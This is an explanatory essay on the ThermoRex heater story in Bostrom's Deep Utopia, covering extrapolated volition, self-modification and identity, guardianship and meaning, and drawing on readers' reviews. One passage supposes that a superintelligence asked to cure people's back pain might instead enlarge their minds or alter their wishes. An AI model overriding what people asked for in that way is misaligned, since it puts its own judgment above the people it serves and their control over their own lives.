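Yudkowsky recognizes that a person can't begin by asking what she would count as wisdom if she were wiser, because that is circular. She can instead ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to that improved self, and so on. He accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind much as long as they are good places to live. But humans begin with hundreds of drives, which limit where the process can take them. Since ThermoRex begins with only a number on a dial, the trustees' early choices would determine nearly everything about where it ends up.

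In a Goodreads review of Bostrom's book, a reader signing as James calls the story an even stronger version of the "CEV of a sheep" problem. CEV stands for "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", the title of Yudkowsky's paper. James doesn't explain the phrase, and it doesn't seem to be an established name, but the problem is easy to reconstruct. A sheep wants grass, safety and the company of its flock. If it knew more and still wanted the same things, it would probably want better grass. If it had a human mind, it might want poetry, but that wish might come more from the human mind than from the sheep. Yudkowsky also wants to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, and a sheep has no wishes about that.

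This could become a practical question for AI designers. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes a version of Yudkowsky's scheme that includes sentient non-humans, so it would have to cover sheep. It would exclude a plain heater unless heaters are sentient, but it might include an upgraded ThermoRex.

The heater's case is harder than a sheep's because a sheep already has a welfare to protect. When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. Someone responsible for a sheep could follow that advice and still feed it and keep the wolves away. If ThermoRex's trustees held off on the first upgrade, they might have no way to benefit the heater in the meantime.

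## What does the story add to the book's argument?

The lectures in *Deep Utopia* are mostly about people, who have wants and memories before anyone improves them, so the relevance of a room heater isn't obvious. Bostrom never mentioned ThermoRex when he discussed the book with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *The path to utopia* (2024). Listeners in the book complain that an answer "got lost in the literary upholstery", but according to the writer Calum Chace, they mean the lecturer's unfinished answer about the meaning of life. Bostrom comes closest to commenting on the story in its closing question, which is about a heater that refuses its upgrade. Readers have proposed some connections with the lectures, and the rest are inferences from what Bostrom says elsewhere.

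### Running one's own life

In a passage that the Goodreads reviewer benny b quotes, Bostrom tells his audience that each of them is in charge of an entire human life, their own, and has "dictatorial powers" over it during every waking hour. He guesses that the average adult ought to be responsible for about one year of human life. The passage isn't about ThermoRex, so the comparison with the trustees is an inference, but a small one, since each person already runs a life for the benefit of whoever is living it.

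At present, people have fairly limited power to change themselves. A man can decide to take up running, but he can't decide to enjoy it. With autopotency, the power to change himself at will, he could. Suppose he then removes his boredom at work, his irritation with his brother and his fear of heights, and likes each result enough to go on and make a thousand more changes. He might end up delighted with his life but have almost nothing in common with the man who took up running. Like the trustees in the story, he would have to ask whether the changes had benefited the original man or replaced him with someone else.

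Bostrom told Greenberg something similar about imagining utopias. Removing a wart probably improves a face, he said, but a surgeon who keeps making improvements eventually produces something nobody finds attractive. He added that people's goals depend on their present circumstances, so a very different future can seem like "somebody else's life". He also told Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that a machine writing new skills into a brain would have to avoid damaging what was already there or changing the personality too much.

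Gradual change may not always be the safest way to stay oneself. The Goodreads reviewer James suggests in his notes on the book that identity may slowly be lost over a very long life even without any engineering, so some large changes could be worth making early if they slow that loss. For example, greatly improving a woman's memory might make her less like herself this year but help her keep more of her identity over a thousand years than she would have otherwise.

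Alexander imagines "utopia-free zones" where people who regret learning whether God exists could have the knowledge erased and their IQ lowered back to 100. He doesn't make the comparison, but such a person would be asking for much the same thing as a heater that wants its AI disconnected. She would have a better claim, since she has lived with both kinds of mind, while ThermoRex has only just acquired a mind.

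### A guardian much cleverer than its ward

In the story, people do everything for a machine, which reverses the roles in the lectures. A superintelligence acting for humanity would be in roughly the same position as the story's trustees, with enormous resources, a beneficiary much simpler than itself, and a duty to do good that doesn't specify what the good is.

This parallel is an inference, but two readers come close to it. Brad Dunn thinks the story is meant to teach readers what kind of choices one makes on a sentient heater's behalf. James's comparison with extrapolating a sheep's wishes is closer, because Yudkowsky proposed extrapolation as an aim for a superintelligence. Another Goodreads reviewer, Ryan, thinks the story is about what happens to something less sophisticated than those around it, which would also describe people among superintelligent machines.

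Suppose people ask such a machine to cure their back pain, and it concludes that they would benefit far more from minds a thousand times larger. The machine might be right. But the trustees could make the same argument for enlarging the heater's mind, and in both cases those in charge would be recommending that the ones in their care become more like them. The machine could also make people content with their back pain, which would take fewer resources, much as the trustees could satisfy the heater by turning down its thermostat.

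Bostrom doesn't think a powerful guardian should just leave things as it finds them. In a footnote that one Goodreads reviewer quotes at length, he imagines advanced visitors who want to preserve Earth's ecosystem in its natural splendor, including its "psychopath killers" and death squads. He calls this attitude appallingly callous. His argument depends on there being victims. Some people would remain in pain if a guardian left humanity alone, but probably no one would suffer if the trustees left a plain heater as it was. So the case for intervening is much stronger for humanity than for ThermoRex, at least until the intervention goes beyond relieving pain.

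Elsewhere in the book Bostrom discusses young children, a more familiar kind of ward. They have hardly any money, no vote and opinions that adults discount, yet adults often organize their own lives around the children's welfare. He is cautious about the example because a situation that suits a child may not suit an adult. It does show that a being can depend on cleverer guardians and still have a very good life. But those guardians were once children themselves, and neither ThermoRex's trustees nor a superintelligence can draw on similar experience.

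Bostrom told Greenberg that the book has a "secret purpose". If things go well, a few people at an AI lab, a government or humanity as a whole will have to decide what they want from the future. He would like them to have something to read first, so that they begin with useful concepts and in a generous, open-minded and playful mood. Otherwise they might give a stock answer or project that day's feelings onto the far future.

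The trustees work well as a comic version of such a group, although that too is an inference. They have more money than they know what to do with, and nobody has a stock answer about what is good for a heater. Someone planning for humanity could answer "freedom" or "happiness" and consider the question settled, but someone planning for ThermoRex has to explain what those words would mean for a heater and why having them would make it better off.

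### What does a heater do when nobody is cold?

People in Bostrom's solved world lose the tasks that used to organize their days. In the Greenberg interview, he compared these tasks to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth gives a human life some of its shape, and he wondered whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs". ThermoRex's only task was to keep a man warm, and that man is now dead. The heater has inherited a tycoon's fortune and will never again need to heat anything for practical reasons, so it faces a small version of the problem the lectures discuss.

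Once exalted, ThermoRex might simply keep heating. Bostrom uses the word *intrinsification* for coming to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, as a man might start gardening for the vegetables and continue for the gardening itself. ThermoRex could come to love warming rooms in much the same way, except that it started with no desires at all.

This future could be boring, even if ThermoRex enjoyed it. Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs. After carving hundreds of thousands of them, he still isn't bored, but his life is extremely boring. A ThermoRex that spent a millennium happily keeping one room at 21°C would be in the same position. However, in a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom suggests that the cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may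 be worth no less than one a century earlier. Warming a room could be a similarly modest and lasting pleasure, provided that ThermoRex also had other things to do.

Bostrom's more active solutions would suit the heater well. People can give themselves *artificial purposes*, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only a club. ThermoRex could challenge itself to warm the house using only its original heating element. People can also continue traditions or honor the dead, and a robot can't do this for them if the tradition calls for their own participation. Similarly, ThermoRex could go on heating Heißerhof's study in his memory, and another heater couldn't take its place.

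Heißerhof illustrates two of the book's themes, though no reviewer seems to have noticed. He valued a machine above his human companions, and Bostrom expects AI companions to become compelling enough that some people will do the same. Bostrom told Greenberg that he wanted to examine whether the disgust this prospect provokes makes sense or is only prejudice. Heißerhof was also attached to one particular heater, though as far as anyone knows the attachment was one-sided. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the more plausible sources of purpose to survive technological maturity, because people value their connection to a particular other and would lose that connection if the other were replaced, even by something better.

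### Could ThermoRex have a meaningful life?

Late in the book Bostrom develops a theory of what gives a life meaning, which he calls "encompassing transcendental purpose". As one Goodreads reader copies out the definition, a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is encompassing, which Chace explains as absorbing a lot of the person's time and energy.
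2. The person has strong reason to embrace it.
3. That reason comes from a context outside the person's own mundane existence.

Chace credits the idea to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose work Bostrom discusses at length, but Hammerton presents it as Bostrom's own theory, built partly from familiar elements.

A plain heater doesn't meet the conditions for meaning because it can't have reasons or embrace anything, though its task is encompassing in the loose sense that heating is all it ever does. Bostrom also writes, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that people who name the meaning of their life are declaring what they stand for and what they are "ultimately up to". ThermoRex couldn't make such a declaration, although Heißerhof could say what it was for.

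The exalted heater could meet the conditions, although its great powers make this harder in some ways. If it devoted itself to keeping poor families warm in winter, it would have a strong reason that lies outside its own life. But a superintelligence might manage the heating of a whole country with a small part of its attention, and then the purpose would hardly be encompassing. Bostrom thinks the more meaningful purposes come from larger and more stable patterns of concern than one individual's, and a heater that has become "maybe even divine", as Alexander puts it, may have trouble finding anything larger than itself. It could still devote itself to understanding the universe or to other beings, if they were enough to occupy it.

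Even if the trustees gave ThermoRex a devotion to Persian poetry so intense that its life felt full of meaning, that wouldn't settle whether its life had meaning. Bostrom's second condition requires a strong reason to embrace the purpose, and a feeling of devotion isn't one. The same applies to people who could adjust their own brains. Jacob Williams, who leans toward hedonism, suspects that Bostrom's search for something more objective than such feelings is somewhat futile.

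Metz's theory gives a different result. In Chace's summary, a meaningful life should improve overall and include some originality and some help to others. ThermoRex's life improves steeply and is certainly original. But it did its known good deeds before it had a mind, and Chace reports that once it has one, it refrains from intervening in human life. Bostrom's theory is easier to satisfy, because a life can be meaningful through loving and appreciating what is good, without producing more of it. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals, so it remains open whether the heater's life is meaningful.

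The comparison between ThermoRex and redundant humans is limited. People in the lectures can't add much to the world because machines do everything better. The exalted ThermoRex is one of those machines, so if it does nothing useful, that is presumably its choice.

### Is this the non-human that Davis was missing?

Davis complains in Arena Magazine that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans could fare at technological maturity. She thinks such a world would mostly contain new kinds of beings, and that any humans who lived to see it would want to change. The economist Robin Hanson raises a related objection in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias. He cares much more about what vastly better creatures would do in the future than about what someone like himself would do.

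Taken literally, Davis's complaint overlooks the heater, which is odd, because she mentions its exaltation and fame earlier in her review. But her wording can be defended, because the story doesn't seem to be set at technological maturity. A talking heater wouldn't become a celebrity in a world full of artificial minds. Bostrom also told Greenberg that he hopes the future goes well for animals and perhaps for digital minds, but that the book sets aside the ethics of digital minds to get to the question of what comes afterwards. Davis seems right about the lectures. The story is a partial exception, though it offers more on whether to create such a being than on how the being would then live.

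Hanson adds that future creatures won't share the values of "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and notes that Bostrom says little about honor or having countless descendants. The trustees could make a similar mistake by giving ThermoRex the tastes of their own time and class.

### What readers made of it

Many readers who were lukewarm about the book liked the story of the heater. Ryan, who thought the book bad in almost every way, calls the story the book's only redeeming value but thinks most of its potential went unused. Jacob Williams says it was easily his favorite part. A July 2025 reviewer who enjoyed the whole book calls the story a standout, arguably worth the price on its own. However, a reader called Adam apologizes for not caring about "the little heater" and still isn't sure what the point was.

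Alexander thought the heater story was very strange, but he found it "more obvious what Bostrom was trying to teach" there than in the fox fable, where he could draw only the vaguest connections to the lectures. Yet in the same Astral Codex Ten review, he complains that none of the book's stories demonstrates any of the principles in the lectures. These views are consistent if the heater story's lesson is about making decisions for someone else, because a board of trustees deliberating over an appliance doesn't show how anyone would live in utopia. Another reader, who also liked this story best, found the book's fiction too esoteric to yield straightforward lessons.

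The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) gives the story its warmest praise, calling it by far the most polished and entertaining digression in the book. The reviewer wants it published separately as an elegant little Christmas book. The suggestion is also a criticism of Bostrom's book, which the reviewer thinks crams four or five books into one without making the parts fit together. A separate edition would probably keep the jokes and the question about refusal. Without the book's lectures on autopotency and superintelligence, though, readers would be less likely to notice that they might one day be in the position of the heater or its trustees.

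Hammerton doesn't discuss ThermoRex, but he weighs the merits of writing philosophy this way. He expects detractors to say that a focused version, without the literary pretensions and tangents, could be a third as long. He expects others to enjoy the wit and the freedom to try out ideas, as he mostly did, and he calls the approach a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment. He especially misses a conventional conclusion explaining what the discussion was for. This omission hurts the lectures more than the story, since a parable can reasonably end on a question, but it may also explain why Adam finished the book still unsure of the heater's purpose in it.
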